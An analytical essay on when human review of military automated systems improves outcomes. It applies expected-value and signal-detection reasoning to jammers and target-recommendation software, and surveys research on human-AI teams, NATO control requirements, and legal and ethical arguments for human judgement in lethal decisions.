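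Near the busy strait, whether review improves the outcome depends on the weather. The signal there had only an 11% chance of coming from a missile, so p is 89% if the jammer transmits anyway. With the same reviewer and no delay, review improves the outcome if R is less than about 81 times W. It doesn't meet that condition when missing a missile is 100 times as bad as jamming a merchant ship, but it does in fog, when missing a missile is only 5 times as bad. Whether review helps can therefore change during a single voyage, even with the same jammer and operator.

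### Reviewing some outputs more closely than others

A commander can review some outputs more closely than others. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a rule for this kind of selective review in software that reads financial documents. A person should check an entry if the expected loss from accepting it exceeds the cost of the check plus the expected loss from errors that remain afterwards. No single confidence threshold therefore suits every entry, because some errors cost much more than others.

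For targets, solving the test for p gives the error probability above which a full review improves the outcome. Suppose the reviewer is as good as in the target case and the loss from delay is 0.2 R. If a wrong strike is no worse than a missed one, as might be true of a vehicle in empty desert, the threshold is 38%. It falls to 4% if W is ten times R, and to 0.4% if W is a hundred times R, as it might be for a house in a crowded street.

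This gives a commander with too few reviewers a principled way to allocate the reviewers' time, provided that the software's scores match real error rates. They may not, since a school that the database lists as a barracks could receive a very high confidence score.

### When the reviewer sees what the machine sees

A reviewer who uses the same database as the software will tend to miss errors that come from that database. In the target case, suppose the reviewer catches 60% of the errors that independent evidence could reveal, but none of the errors that come from the shared data.

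| Share of errors that come from shared data | Errors stopped out of 100 | Without delay, review pays if |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | W > 0.75 R |
| Half | 30 | W > 1.5 R |
| 90% | 6 | W > 7.5 R |

This quantifies Stanford FSI's argument that oversight based on identical inputs might be illusory. Even the reviewer in the last row could be worth having if wrong strikes kill civilians and missed strikes can be carried out later. But that reviewer still misses 94 of the 100 errors, so a true public assurance that a person checked every target would be nearly worthless.

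Engineers can describe the same problem with *signal detection theory*, which measures how well someone can tell a real signal from noise. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) puts the upper limit on the combined sensitivity of a person and a machine at the square root of the sum of their squared sensitivities. If the machine's sensitivity is 2 and the person's is 1.5, the pair can reach at most 2.5. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the person alone would detect 44% of threats, the machine alone 64% and the ideal pair 80%.

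That calculation treats their errors as independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the ideal pair detects only 67%. At a correlation of 0.75 it detects 64%, the same as the machine alone, so adding the person's judgment doesn't improve detection even when the two judgments are combined perfectly.

Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled an operator and an automatic alarm as partly correlated detectors. Engineers usually choose the alarm threshold that gives the machine its best balance of detections and false alarms. Sorkin and Woods found that this threshold does not give the best performance for the machine and operator together, because their joint performance also depends on how the operator monitors. A manufacturer that tests a jammer without its crew may therefore choose the wrong threshold.

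Shared data can also make people overconfident. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models people who treat a machine's advice as independent evidence when it partly repeats what they already know. Suppose an officer thinks there is a 20% chance that a house is a command post. An informant's report that is four times as likely if the house is a command post than if it isn't should raise this to 50%. If software then flags the house based on the same report, an officer who counts the report twice arrives at 80%.

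In the model of Amin and colleagues, people with little overlap benefit from the AI system's advice. People with moderate overlap do worse with a weak AI system than without one. With high overlap, assistance is never the best arrangement, and either the person or the machine should decide alone. This is a theoretical result about one kind of mistake, which better-trained people might avoid, but it shows that giving a reviewer accurate information can lower d.

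### Rare errors that averages hide

The test is easy to misuse if W is an average. Suppose one system makes 100 errors in 1,000 recommendations, and each wastes a missile on empty ground, a loss of 1 unit. Another system makes 20 errors in 1,000: 19 waste a missile in the same way, and one is a strike on an occupied school, which for the sake of argument counts as a loss of 1,000 units. The second system is more accurate (98% against 90%), but its errors cause a total loss of 1,019 units, compared with 100 for the first.

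A reviewer's average d can mislead in the same way. A reviewer who stops 12 of the second system's errors but misses the school strike has a d of 60% and prevents a loss of 12 units. Another who stops only the school strike has a d of 5% but prevents a loss of 1,000 units. An analyst should therefore calculate p × d × W for each kind of error and add up the results.

People drew very different conclusions from Patriot's record in 2003 for much the same reason. In a statement, the U.S. Army stressed that Patriot had "undoubtedly saved many lives", while a U.S. Army Research Laboratory report called its friendly-fire rate unacceptable. According to MIT Technology Review, the Defense Science Board judged the system a "substantial success" but criticised the largely automatic way crews operated it.

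SpaceNews reported that the board also thought operators should have had a greater role in choosing targets. A greater role would help only if the operators could tell friend from foe better than the software. The crew that shot down the Tornado had almost no independent information, so more authority alone would have done little to raise d. The board's criticisms of the identification equipment and the failure to combine data from different sensors may matter more.

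### What experiments on people and AI have found

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI performed better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64), but worse than people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Hedges' g is roughly the difference between two groups' average performance, measured in standard deviations.

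The relevant figure depends on what the alternative is. If law or policy requires a person to approve every strike, the software cannot act alone, and the 0.64 suggests it may help the people who must decide. A jammer can act alone, so the −0.23 is more relevant to its captain's decision.

It matters a great deal who is better at the task. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI outperformed people, adding them made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, which used the same design for different tasks:

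| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The AI was wrong 27% of the time on both the bird task and the hotel review task. To reach 90% accuracy on the birds, people must have corrected at least 17 of every 27 AI errors. On the hotel reviews, they introduced more errors than they corrected. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

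Accuracy counts all errors equally, so in the test W equals R. Suppose the participants corrected 5 wrong answers in every 100 and rejected 9 right ones. Accuracy would fall by the observed 4 points. But if a wrong output did twice as much harm as a rejected right one, their involvement would have been worthwhile. Vaccaro and colleagues make a similar point about medicine and bail decisions, where it may be right to include people who are less accurate on average if they prevent rare and very harmful errors.

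There are other reasons to be cautious about applying these averages to war. The participants included doctors, students and people doing paid online tasks, and few laboratory tasks involve an opponent who studies the system's weaknesses. About 98% of the variation in the −0.23 comparison came from differences between the studies rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to any particular system. The 0.64 figure also showed signs of publication bias, so it may be too high.

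In *AutoAnalysis*, a larger analysis of newer technology, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and code 420 papers on generative AI. Again, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone in the 171 results that allowed this comparison (g = −0.35). The combination did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although this is only a correlation. People checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage. The analysis also excluded rule-based aids and simple classifiers, so it is more relevant to language models that search intelligence data than to a jammer that matches pulses to a library.

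Some of the disappointing results may come from the way researchers run these experiments. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. Only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the correct answers as they went along, and the typical experiment had 30 trials and no practice. AI explanations were associated with better results than either the human or the AI achieved alone when people also received this feedback (g = 0.30), and with worse results when they didn't (g = −0.31). The first figure is uncertain, and no study had varied the feedback experimentally.

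Soldiers may spend years with a system, which gives them more time to learn than 30 trials would. But feedback in war is often late or missing, because it is hard to confirm that jamming worked and a reviewer may not learn for months who was in a building.

Better machines may also change how people review them. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) analyses seven clinical cases and describes a "dominance trap", in which a much stronger machine discourages people from correcting it, lowering d. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (Vu, Haase and colleagues, 2025), people whose machine far outperformed them felt that they contributed too little. This points to a rise in f, because such people could intervene more often than necessary.

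Either change would make review harder to justify. If the software in the target case improved until p was 2%, and the reviewer then stopped only 30% of its errors, W would have to exceed 8.2 R instead of 0.75 R. But Campagner and colleagues also found that people and software together can outperform either alone, even when the people show automation bias, as long as the two tend to make different errors.

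### What the test leaves out

Nobody outside the armed forces has reliable values for p, d and f, and the forces may not have them either. Two of Patriot's 11 engagements were wrong, which gives a 95% confidence interval for the true error rate of about 2% to 52% if the engagements are treated as independent. Over that range, with the jammer case's reviewer and no delay, the threshold that W must exceed for review to improve the outcome varies from 0.09 R to 4.3 R. Estimating f is especially hard because when a reviewer rejects a target, often nobody finds out whether the software was right.

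Not knowing how closely the person's errors and the machine's are correlated adds to the problem. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) examines when a person can be sure of benefiting from a machine's advice without knowing the exact probabilities. If their errors tend to coincide, a sure benefit requires the machine to be better, and the person's own judgment to be worse, in proportion to the correlation.

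An opponent can also change the probabilities on purpose, which a p of 2% measured in peacetime exercises does not take into account. If a force reviews only the targets about which its software is unsure, the opponent can build decoys that score highly. If a person must approve every jamming response, the opponent can launch more missiles at once to make any delay more harmful. But removing the reviewer is also risky, because an opponent who finds a reliable way to fool the software can use it repeatedly.

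The values of W and R are partly moral judgments. In the jammer case, an analyst who thinks W is twice R will let the jammer run without a reviewer, while one who thinks it is ten times R will want a reviewer if the delay is short. They may disagree because one gives more weight to the ship's own sailors and the other to the crew of a merchant vessel, who have no say in the calculation. The law also limits the calculation, because a force cannot excuse an unlawful strike by citing its success in the other 999 cases.

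Sheridan and Parasuraman recognised that expected value is not the only possible criterion. A government might accept a worse average outcome in return for a smaller chance of catastrophe, which would be sensible when a warning of nuclear attack could be false. Someone who thinks that only a person may decide to kill will want a human decision even where that lowers the expected value.

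## How can control be designed, trained and tested?

An armed force may want people to control a system because control improves results, or because law or ethics requires it. Boardman and McNeish reported at a 2024 NATO symposium, in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, that Boardman and Butcher had given these two aims separate names in earlier research for NATO. *Effective* human control helps a system perform well and succeed militarily, while *meaningful* human control ensures that people meet their legal and ethical obligations when they use it.

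A force can have effective control without meaningful control, or the reverse. A crew that keeps its ship safe by quickly correcting the jammer has effective control, but not meaningful control if nobody thought about the merchant ships nearby. A reviewer who studies each mobile launcher until it has driven away may have meaningful control, but it isn't effective. Boardman and McNeish, who work at a British defence laboratory, also warn of *nominal* control, in which a person is present mainly to satisfy a policy and takes the blame for failures they could not have prevented.

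### NATO's requirements for control

Boardman and McNeish build on six dimensions of control from earlier research: how far people can choose freely among the possible actions, change the system's behaviour, take enough time, understand the situation, understand the system, and predict what it will do. A reviewer with 20 seconds per target may have full authority to reject each one, but has little time or understanding.

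The NATO research group HFM-330 turned these dimensions into draft requirements for engineers. One requires a system to give a trained person "[sufficient time]" to understand the situation, predict the system's behaviour and act. The square brackets mark a value that each project must fill in. This improves on general principles because engineers can test a number, but most of the disagreement about control is about what that number should be.

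Another draft requirement, which suits fast systems, is to provide enough information about the likely situation during any period when the system will act unsupervised. A captain switching the jammer to automatic would therefore need a forecast of merchant traffic as well as information about the ships already nearby.

The NATO Science and Technology Organization group's final report, *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems* (2025), classifies control by when people exercise it, how many people share it, and whether it is direct or indirect. The report, which NATO released in January 2026, presents 17 potential approaches, including design practices, measures of situation awareness and training, according to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems*. Nordic Defence Sector reports that the group found no universal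 solution and hopes others will develop these methods further.

The report also contains a "bowtie model", which Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues set out in a research handbook chapter, *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems*. The model connects people and machines with the organisations and societies around them. This breadth makes it more useful for tracing a reviewer's lack of time to a distant staffing decision than for measuring how much control the reviewer has.

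### Deciding which judgements stay human

Designers first have to divide the work between people and machines. In *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) propose that people make every *moral decision*, which is any decision that affects human values such as safety or privacy. A machine may carry out a moral decision that people have already made. For example, a guided torpedo carries out the decision to attack a particular ship, but an unmanned vessel that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat comes closer to deciding for itself. Van Diggelen and colleagues concede that there is no clear boundary. By their definition, choosing the score at which a vehicle joins the target list is a moral decision, even if an engineer treats it as a technical setting.

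Their method has three phases, which designers repeat as the system develops:

1. **Analysis.** Designers establish what the machine senses and how it learns. With soldiers, ethicists and representatives of civilians, they write scenarios, including ones in which things go wrong, and look for points where values conflict.
2. **Design.** They restrict autonomous operation to suitable conditions and divide the tasks. The Goalkeeper naval gun, for instance, fires autonomously only in open water against fast incoming missiles.
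3. **Evaluation.** They measure whether people felt in control, whether they had the expertise, time and awareness to decide well, and whether they later considered the team's decisions ethical.

Designers divide the tasks using reusable arrangements called *team design patterns*. In one pattern, a drone surveys an area until its operator sees civilians and takes over. In another, the operator sets a rule before the mission that forbids the drone from flying low over civilians, which requires less attention during the flight but more foresight. Designers can also combine limits set beforehand with a final human decision. A later paper, *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence* (van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass, 2024), proposes five patterns and argues that the degree of control varies with the setting and the competence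 of the people and machines.

The 2023 paper describes an early trial of the method with eight soldiers. They walked on a treadmill through a virtual search-and-rescue mission with unarmed, dog-shaped robots, and returned a week later to discuss which values mattered in the mission. Several said that control should not add to their workload by making them approve many of the robots' activities. They also felt less in control when they could not see what a robot was doing. In response, the designers added requirements to limit communication and to show each robot's location and activity.

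The trial shows that designers can find such problems cheaply before anyone builds the system, but the soldiers tried only one early design, so it does not show that the method increases control. Feeling in control is also weak evidence of control, since a reviewer who trusts bad software completely may feel in control too. Asking team members later whether the team acted ethically has a similar weakness if nobody has told them about their mistakes.

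### Interface design, testing and training

UNIDIR (2022), the UN's disarmament research institute, treats the interface as a practical means of control that supports both awareness of the situation and understanding of the weapon's status. A system can hide a problem by compensating for it. Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, give the example of an unmanned boat that runs its engine harder because seaweed has fouled the propeller. The operator should see that the engine is working harder before it reaches its limit. Similarly, a receiver that lowers its sensitivity when overloaded could show the crew how much sensitivity it has lost. Cowen and Williams, who work for a consultancy, argue from experience and offer no data.

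Tests should cover the operators as well as the equipment. Consultants advising USAARL, the U.S. Army's aeromedical research laboratory, recommended using scenarios to test how new technology affects pilots' decisions and awareness. Boardman and McNeish also want connected systems tested together, because people can control each one separately and still lose control of the combination. The Phalanx gun that fired at another ship's chaff is an example. But tests help only if someone acts on the results. Patriot's encrypted identification mode had performed badly in many exercises before the 2003 shootings.

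Training people on failures has better support. In the 1993 complacency experiment, volunteers noticed far more failures when the automation's reliability varied. The British inquiry found that the Patriot soldiers had little practice with false alarms. Cowen and Williams recommend frequent simulated practice with critical events. If nine reviewers each practise for four hours a month, the force gives up time for 72 half-hour target reviews each month.

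*Towards Improved Pathways for Human–Machine Teaming in Command and Control* (NATO Command and Control Centre of Excellence, 2026) reports on a workshop whose participants listed trust, training and knowledge of the system among the essentials. However, more trust is not always better, and crews of systems like Patriot also need training in when to doubt what the screen shows.

### Rules of use: approval or veto?

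Rules of use limit targets, places and times. They also specify whether the system needs an operator's approval to act (a person in the loop) or can act unless the operator vetoes it (a person on the loop). These arrangements can produce identical results if the operator attends to every case, but they differ when the operator does nothing, perhaps because of overwork or a broken radio link.

Suppose software recommends 100 targets, of which 10 are wrong, and a reviewer reaches only 40 before the deadline. The reviewer stops 60% of the wrong targets and mistakenly stops 5% of the right ones. The average outcome is as follows.

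| Rule | The 60 unreviewed targets | Wrong targets struck | Right targets not struck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | No strike | 1.6 | 55.8 |
| Veto | Strike | 7.6 | 1.8 |

The veto produces 6 more wrong strikes and 54 more right ones, so on expected value alone it is better only if a wrong strike is less than 9 times as bad as a missed one. For a jammer that is wrong 2% of the time, the threshold is 49 times. A veto is reasonable for a jammer in open water, where hesitation could sink the ship, but not for strikes on buildings, which can wait. A veto is also harder to justify legally for strikes, because attackers must do what is feasible to verify a target, and a reviewer who never reached the case has not verified it.

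Cowen and Williams generally prefer to require operators' approval because it keeps them engaged, except when there is almost no time. This is plausible, but a person who approves hundreds of items may stop reading them. The interface can also turn approval into something close to a veto without any change in the rules. If every target on a list is ticked by default and one button approves them all, a reviewer has to make an effort only to stop a strike.

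### Measures against over-reliance

Automation bias and complacency can weaken either rule. Four measures might help. The reviewer time they require is easiest to compare for a force that reviews 100 targets a day for 30 minutes each, or 50 reviewer-hours a day.

**Showing uncertainty and sources** lets reviewers see how old the evidence is and open the images behind a label. If this takes three minutes per target, it adds five hours of work for every 100 targets reviewed in a day. Experiments on displaying confidence have given mixed results, and explanations increased the workload of the Army aviators in Vogl and colleagues' study. The most useful details are probably those that reviewers can check, rather than a figure such as "91% confidence". For example, reviewers who see that the last image is from 2016 can look for a newer one.

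**Asking for a judgement first** means that reviewers record what they see in the video before the software shows its label. This makes them less likely to interpret the video to fit the label, and it leaves a record of any disagreement. If this adds ten minutes per target, it takes nearly 17 hours a day, or just over three if the commander reserves it for the 20 riskiest targets. It does not fully prevent over-reliance, which still appeared in Horowitz and Kahn's study even though participants identified each aircraft before they received advice. Reviewers also know that the software selected this vehicle from hundreds of others, which already hints at the label.

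**Planting known errors** means adding false cases to the reviewers' work and recording whether they notice. Airport security does this by adding fictional weapons to X-ray images of luggage. Five planted cases a day take two and a half hours to review, and staff also need time to make them convincing. Planted errors may keep reviewers alert by making failures less rare. But a reviewer could approve a false target that then reaches a weapon, so planting errors is safer in exercises. In live operations, a force would need a reliable way to stop a planted case from leading to a strike.

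**Limiting cases per reviewer** adds no time to each case, but a force with too few reviewers must then postpone some targets, as in the earlier staffing example. The limit achieves nothing if the commander instead approves the excess targets without review. Research linking heavy workload to complacency supports setting a limit but doesn't establish what it should be.

### Logging and review after use

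A log should record the software version, what the reviewer saw, the date of each source, which sources the reviewer opened, and who made the decision. Software can collect most of this automatically, but spending a minute writing down the reason for each decision would add 100 minutes a day. The main evidence for logging comes from investigations. The Pentagon reportedly could not determine whether AI had played a role in strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, something a basic log would have shown.

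Boardman and McNeish consider review especially important after engineers retrain a model or a force moves it to a new environment. They also want staff to have a way to report a loss of control. *A Socio-Technical Feedback Loop* (2024) gives a simplified example in which guns protect a defence zone from vehicles carrying explosives, and a human guard can order them to fire. Problems can build up in the machinery, in the way the team divides responsibility, or in society, for example if the system discriminates against a population group. A review that checked only whether the guns worked would miss the last two. In targeting, reviewers also need reports from outside the force, because a mistaken strike may look the same in the log as a correct one.

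### A test of control for the target case

NATO STO's summary of the 2024 symposium called for robust measures of meaningful human control. *Team Metrics* (2024) makes a similar case for monitoring teams that control several drones. For the target case, a force could combine four quantities it can already collect. The standards in the table are illustrative.

| Quantity | How to measure it | Possible standard | How it can mislead |
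|---|---|---|---|
| Share of planted errors caught | Mix known errors with known correct targets and count rejections of each | At least 80% of errors caught; at most 5% of correct targets rejected | Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones |
| Time per case | Log the time and the sources opened | Enough time to examine the evidence | A reviewer may leave a video open without watching it |
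| Override rate | Count the recommendations that reviewers reject | None by itself | Very different situations can produce the same rate |
| Ability to explain | Question reviewers later about a random sample and compare their answers with the log | At least 90% of explanations match the log | People can invent good reasons afterwards |

The correct targets are necessary because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every planted error. The errors should be of different kinds, such as an outdated database entry, two people merged into one record, and a crane labelled as a launcher. The force should report the results for each kind separately, since a reviewer might catch every mislabelled crane but miss every outdated entry. If even careful reviewers miss the outdated entries, they probably need better sources rather than more training.

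The time a reviewer takes can be more reliable as evidence of a lack of control than as proof of control. If the relevant video lasts two minutes and the reviewer approved the target after 20 seconds, the reviewer did not watch all of it. To test the reviewer's explanation, an officer who did not take part could ask what evidence supported the decision apart from the software's conclusion, and what would have changed the decision. Comparing the answers with the log matters because some airline pilots in the automation-bias research remembered evidence that had never appeared.

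A low override rate alone is not evidence that the software works or that reviewers approve its recommendations without scrutiny. Armed forces may cite it for the first claim and critics for the second. The table compares two units that each review 1,000 recommendations.

| | Good software, attentive reviewers | Poor software, inattentive reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 20 | 200 |
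| Wrong recommendations rejected | 18 | 12 |
| Right recommendations rejected | 2 | 8 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Wrong targets approved | 2 | 188 |
| Expected catches among 50 planted errors | 45 | 3 |

The planted errors distinguish the two units at once. They also make the override rate informative. If *d* and *f* are again the shares of wrong and right outputs that reviewers reject, and *o* is the override rate, the software's own error rate is

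p = (o − f) / (d − f)

For the attentive unit, d is 90% and f is about 0.2%, which gives an error rate of 2%. For the inattentive unit, d is 6% and f is 1%, which gives an error rate of 20%. The calculation works only if real errors are about as hard to catch as planted ones. A high override rate is no better evidence of effective review than a low one, because reviewers who reject a fifth of targets at random will have a 20% override rate without improving anything. Commanders should therefore not give reviewers an override quota.

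The test needs a fairly large sample. If reviewers catch 9 of 10 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for their true rate runs from about 60% to 98%. If they catch 45 of 50, it narrows to between 79% and 96%. With five planted cases a day shared across a team of nine, the team reaches 50 cases in ten working days, but reaching 50 for each reviewer would take 90 working days. An exercise before deployment could provide the same information much sooner.

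### Can these measures survive wartime tempo?

One objection is that forces will abandon all this when a war begins. NATO STO's symposium summary expressed concern that human factors would again become the "first victim of speed". Boardman and McNeish accept that supervision during operation may be impossible when an opponent blocks communications, a defence must react too quickly, or there are too many systems to watch. They conclude that people must then exercise control earlier. They also expect that reassessing control quickly during an operation will be hard, but think it necessary because conditions change.

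The objection is strongest when the enemy sets the pace. A ship's crew has to respond before an incoming missile hits, and a mobile launcher may fire before a reviewer has finished. But commanders set much of the pace in the target case. The opening assault on Iran was so large because political leaders wanted it to be. American forces could have reviewed fixed sites earlier or struck some of them later. Delay would have brought a military disadvantage, since surprise helps an attacker, but commanders could have chosen to accept it.

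Measurements from exercises can show how many more errors reviewers miss when they work faster. Suppose two reviewers have 12 hours a day between them, 10% of recommendations are wrong, and reviewers catch 80% of the errors when they spend 30 minutes on each target but only 30% when they spend five. At the slower pace they review 24 targets a day and approve a wrong one about every two days. At the faster pace they review 144 a day and approve about ten wrong ones, which is six times as many targets but 21 times as many wrong approvals. A commander might still choose the faster pace, but could not claim that the reviewers provide the same protection.

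## Why is it hard to say precisely what justifies human intervention?

A military force can plant errors to test its reviewers, and might find that they catch 80% of mistakes at one pace and 30% at another. That result doesn't settle whether 80% is enough, or whether a person should still decide if software caught more. The answers depend on the reason for having a person intervene, and the usual reasons support different rules.

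Amoroso and Tamburrini give human operators three roles in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, a report for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. Operators should act as a fail-safe to prevent a malfunction from harming civilians. Their involvement should make it possible to hold someone accountable. It should also ensure that a moral agent, not a machine, makes decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property. Many lawyers add that the law of armed conflict already requires human judgement.

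### Catching failures

The case for a human fail-safe has two premises. The first is that automated systems make dangerous mistakes that a person would notice, and the second is that a person who can intervene will stop enough of them to matter. Amoroso and Tamburrini support the first by citing the errors that altered inputs can cause, as in the nuclear-warning example. If both premises are true, a force that removes the person exposes civilians to avoidable harm.

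Both premises are about performance, so measurements can refute them. Human review can make results worse by the expected-value test described earlier, and it becomes harder to justify as the software improves. The argument no longer applies to any task that the machine does better alone, so anyone who thinks that a person must *always* decide whether to kill needs a different argument.

The argument also justifies only a check, which need not be human. Wood suggests that a weapon could run several recognition programs on different sensors, each able to block an attack. If a heat sensor with its own software catches more mislabelled cranes than a tired reviewer does, the argument is a reason to use the sensor instead.

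A defender of human intervention can reply that several programs may fail together, especially if engineers trained them on similar data, while a person can notice something no engineer anticipated, such as the play markings at the Minab school. This is a good reason to keep people involved, particularly against an opponent trying to fool the software. But it still depends on which errors people catch, and further testing could overturn it.

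Amoroso and colleagues consider the fail-safe role especially important for decision-support systems. They anticipate the objection that the role is redundant because a person always makes the final decision, and answer that working conditions like those reported in Gaza can leave only a façade of control. This is a convincing reason to improve reviewers' conditions, but it doesn't show that reviewers in better conditions would outperform the software.

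### Being answerable

The argument from answerability runs as follows:

1. When a weapon kills someone unlawfully, some person should answer for it.
2. It is fair to hold people answerable only for what they could foresee and influence.
3. Sometimes nobody could sufficiently foresee or influence what an autonomous weapon did.
4. Using such weapons therefore leads to some unlawful deaths for which nobody can fairly answer.

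Philosophers use the term *responsibility gap* for cases where nobody can fairly be blamed for what a machine does. Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) applies the idea to weapons. It argues that the programmers cannot predict everything a highly autonomous system will do, the commanding officer does not control its choice of target, and nobody can meaningfully punish a machine.

Amoroso and Tamburrini give a legal version of the argument. A conviction for an international crime requires a mental element, such as intent, knowledge or recklessness. The commander, the engineers and the officials who reviewed the weapon could each point to their limited role and to the system's unpredictability. An act that would be a war crime if a soldier had chosen the target might then lead to no conviction.

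The third premise is the weakest, because people may be able to ensure that someone is responsible before they activate the weapon. Wood argues that someone who understands a weapon, limits its use and sends it out remains responsible for what it does. If its sensors cannot tell a tank from a bulldozer and an officer sends it to a building site, the officer is responsible for any attack on a bulldozer.

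Devitt's advance control directives apply the same idea to systems that act faster than people. Officers could slow the system down in a simulation, work through its decisions one at a time, and record what it may do in a future operation. After an incident, investigators could compare what the system did with what the directive allowed. Devitt acknowledges that such a record may not explain behaviour that emerged unexpectedly, and leaves open whether autonomous systems can be predictable enough.

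So a gap in responsibility remains for harm that a careful person could not have foreseen, but ordinary weapons have the same gap. People decided to fire at the Tornado, and American investigators concluded that they had followed existing procedures, so human approval doesn't guarantee that anyone is to blame. The argument is more serious if autonomy makes unforeseeable harm common, as it might with a jammer that keeps learning during a mission.

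Adding a human operator can even make responsibility less fair. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, calls this problem the *moral crumple zone*, a term she coined. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human operator can similarly absorb the blame when a complex system fails, even if that person had little control over it. This protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it. A reviewer who approves a wrong target because superiors allowed only 20 seconds to check it could easily be blamed in this way.

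Amoroso and colleagues describe an incentive that seems to work in the opposite direction, because an operator who follows bad advice can blame the AI, but one who wrongly overrides it cannot. The two accounts are compatible, because the operator's excuse may not convince superiors or the public. The organisation that bought the system also has a reason to blame the operator after a failure, and whose explanation is accepted may depend on who holds the records.

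Stop Killer Robots told UN delegates in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that meaningful responsibility is possible only with meaningful human control. This is plausible as a condition for fair blame. A force could meet it by giving the reviewer more time and evidence, but it could also meet it without improving intervention in each strike, by holding responsible the commander who assigned two reviewers to 100 targets a day.

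### Moral agency and dignity

Arguments from dignity start from the premise that a decision to kill should come from someone who can understand what a death means and could be moved to spare the person, so they do not depend on whether humans or machines make fewer mistakes. On this view, a machine can do neither, so letting it decide fails to respect the people it kills, even if they are lawful targets. Amoroso and Tamburrini write that people attacked by an autonomous weapon can never appeal to the humanity they share with those on the other side.

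The argument from human dignity favours human decision-makers even when they make more mistakes than software. Suppose that software choosing targets alone would wrongly kill two civilians in every 100 strikes, and human decision-makers would wrongly kill three. It would be hard to explain to the family of the additional civilian killed how leaving the decision to humans respected human dignity.

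Defenders of human intervention might point to criminal trials, where many people would want a human judge even if software convicted fewer innocent people. But a defendant can speak to the judge, whereas someone under an air strike usually cannot speak to anybody. Artillery crews firing at map coordinates never hear an appeal either, and armies have long considered artillery acceptable. The comparison therefore supports only the narrower claim that somebody should at least have considered whether killing these people was right.

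Wood denies that the machine decides anything, so he attributes the decision to whoever sent it. This reply is strong when a soldier sends a weapon to destroy every armoured vehicle in one square of the map. It is weaker when software selects individual people, because the person who started it may never have considered any of them.

Wood himself comes close to the dignity argument when he writes, about decision support, that people who merely defer to a machine are no longer making moral choices and have become cogs in it. If he is right, a reviewer who checks only whether a suspected militant is male is not exercising the moral agency that the argument requires. The reviewer has to think about the person, and a signature cannot show whether the reviewer did.

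The argument from human dignity hardly applies to jamming a radar, because the target is a machine and jamming it normally injures nobody. Amoroso and Tamburrini's version also covers decisions about property, so it might apply to the owner of a merchant ship whose radar stops working. But banks already let software block payment cards, and few people regard this as an affront to dignity. Extending the argument to every effect on property would make it less convincing for decisions to kill, where it matters most. It applies to electronic attack mainly when someone expects the jamming to kill, for example by making aircraft collide.

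### Does the law already require human judgement?

Lawyers who say that international humanitarian law requires human judgement can point to its rules on proportionality and precautions. These duties fall on the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks, and whether civilian harm is excessive depends heavily on context. The ICRC therefore concluded in 2019 that those people must make "context-specific judgements" themselves, and that AI systems, expressly including decision-support systems, must enable them to do so.

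Jensen (2020), an American law professor, quotes the ICRC's view and rejects it in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*. He argues that the rules require an analysis before an attack but do not say that a human must perform it, and that a machine may one day do it as well as a person, or better. He also quotes Masahiro Kurosaki, who argues that the law is centred on humans because of its history and could develop differently.

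Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), in *Out of the Loop*, had opposed a ban on autonomous weapons for related reasons. They accepted that existing law would forbid some conceivable ones outright, while others would be unlawful only if a force used them in a way that broke the rules. They warned that a ban might rule out weapons that would harm fewer civilians than existing ones.

Both sides can agree that only people and states have legal duties, as the UN expert group's drafts affirm. Jensen in effect treats proportionality like a tax return. A taxpayer must file a correct return but may let software calculate it, and remains liable if the result is wrong. The ICRC's supporters could answer that a tax calculation has a correct result, whereas no formula determines how many civilian deaths destroying a missile battery can justify. A commander who accepts the software's answer without considering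 it has not judged whether the harm is excessive.

The current rules require precautions as well as lawful results, so they are incompatible with the more extreme view that only results matter. An officer who bombs a house without checking who is inside has failed to take precautions, even if everyone inside turns out to be an enemy soldier. Jensen's view is compatible with this requirement because he accepts that someone or something must perform the analysis. The serious disagreement is about whether a machine may do it.

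Jensen also relied on the fact that states in the UN talks had not acknowledged a legal requirement for human involvement in selecting and engaging targets. This point is weaker now. The UN expert group, the CCW GGE on LAWS, included "assessment of legal obligations by a human" among the measures states should take in its December 2025 draft, and its final report kept a requirement of control and human judgement.

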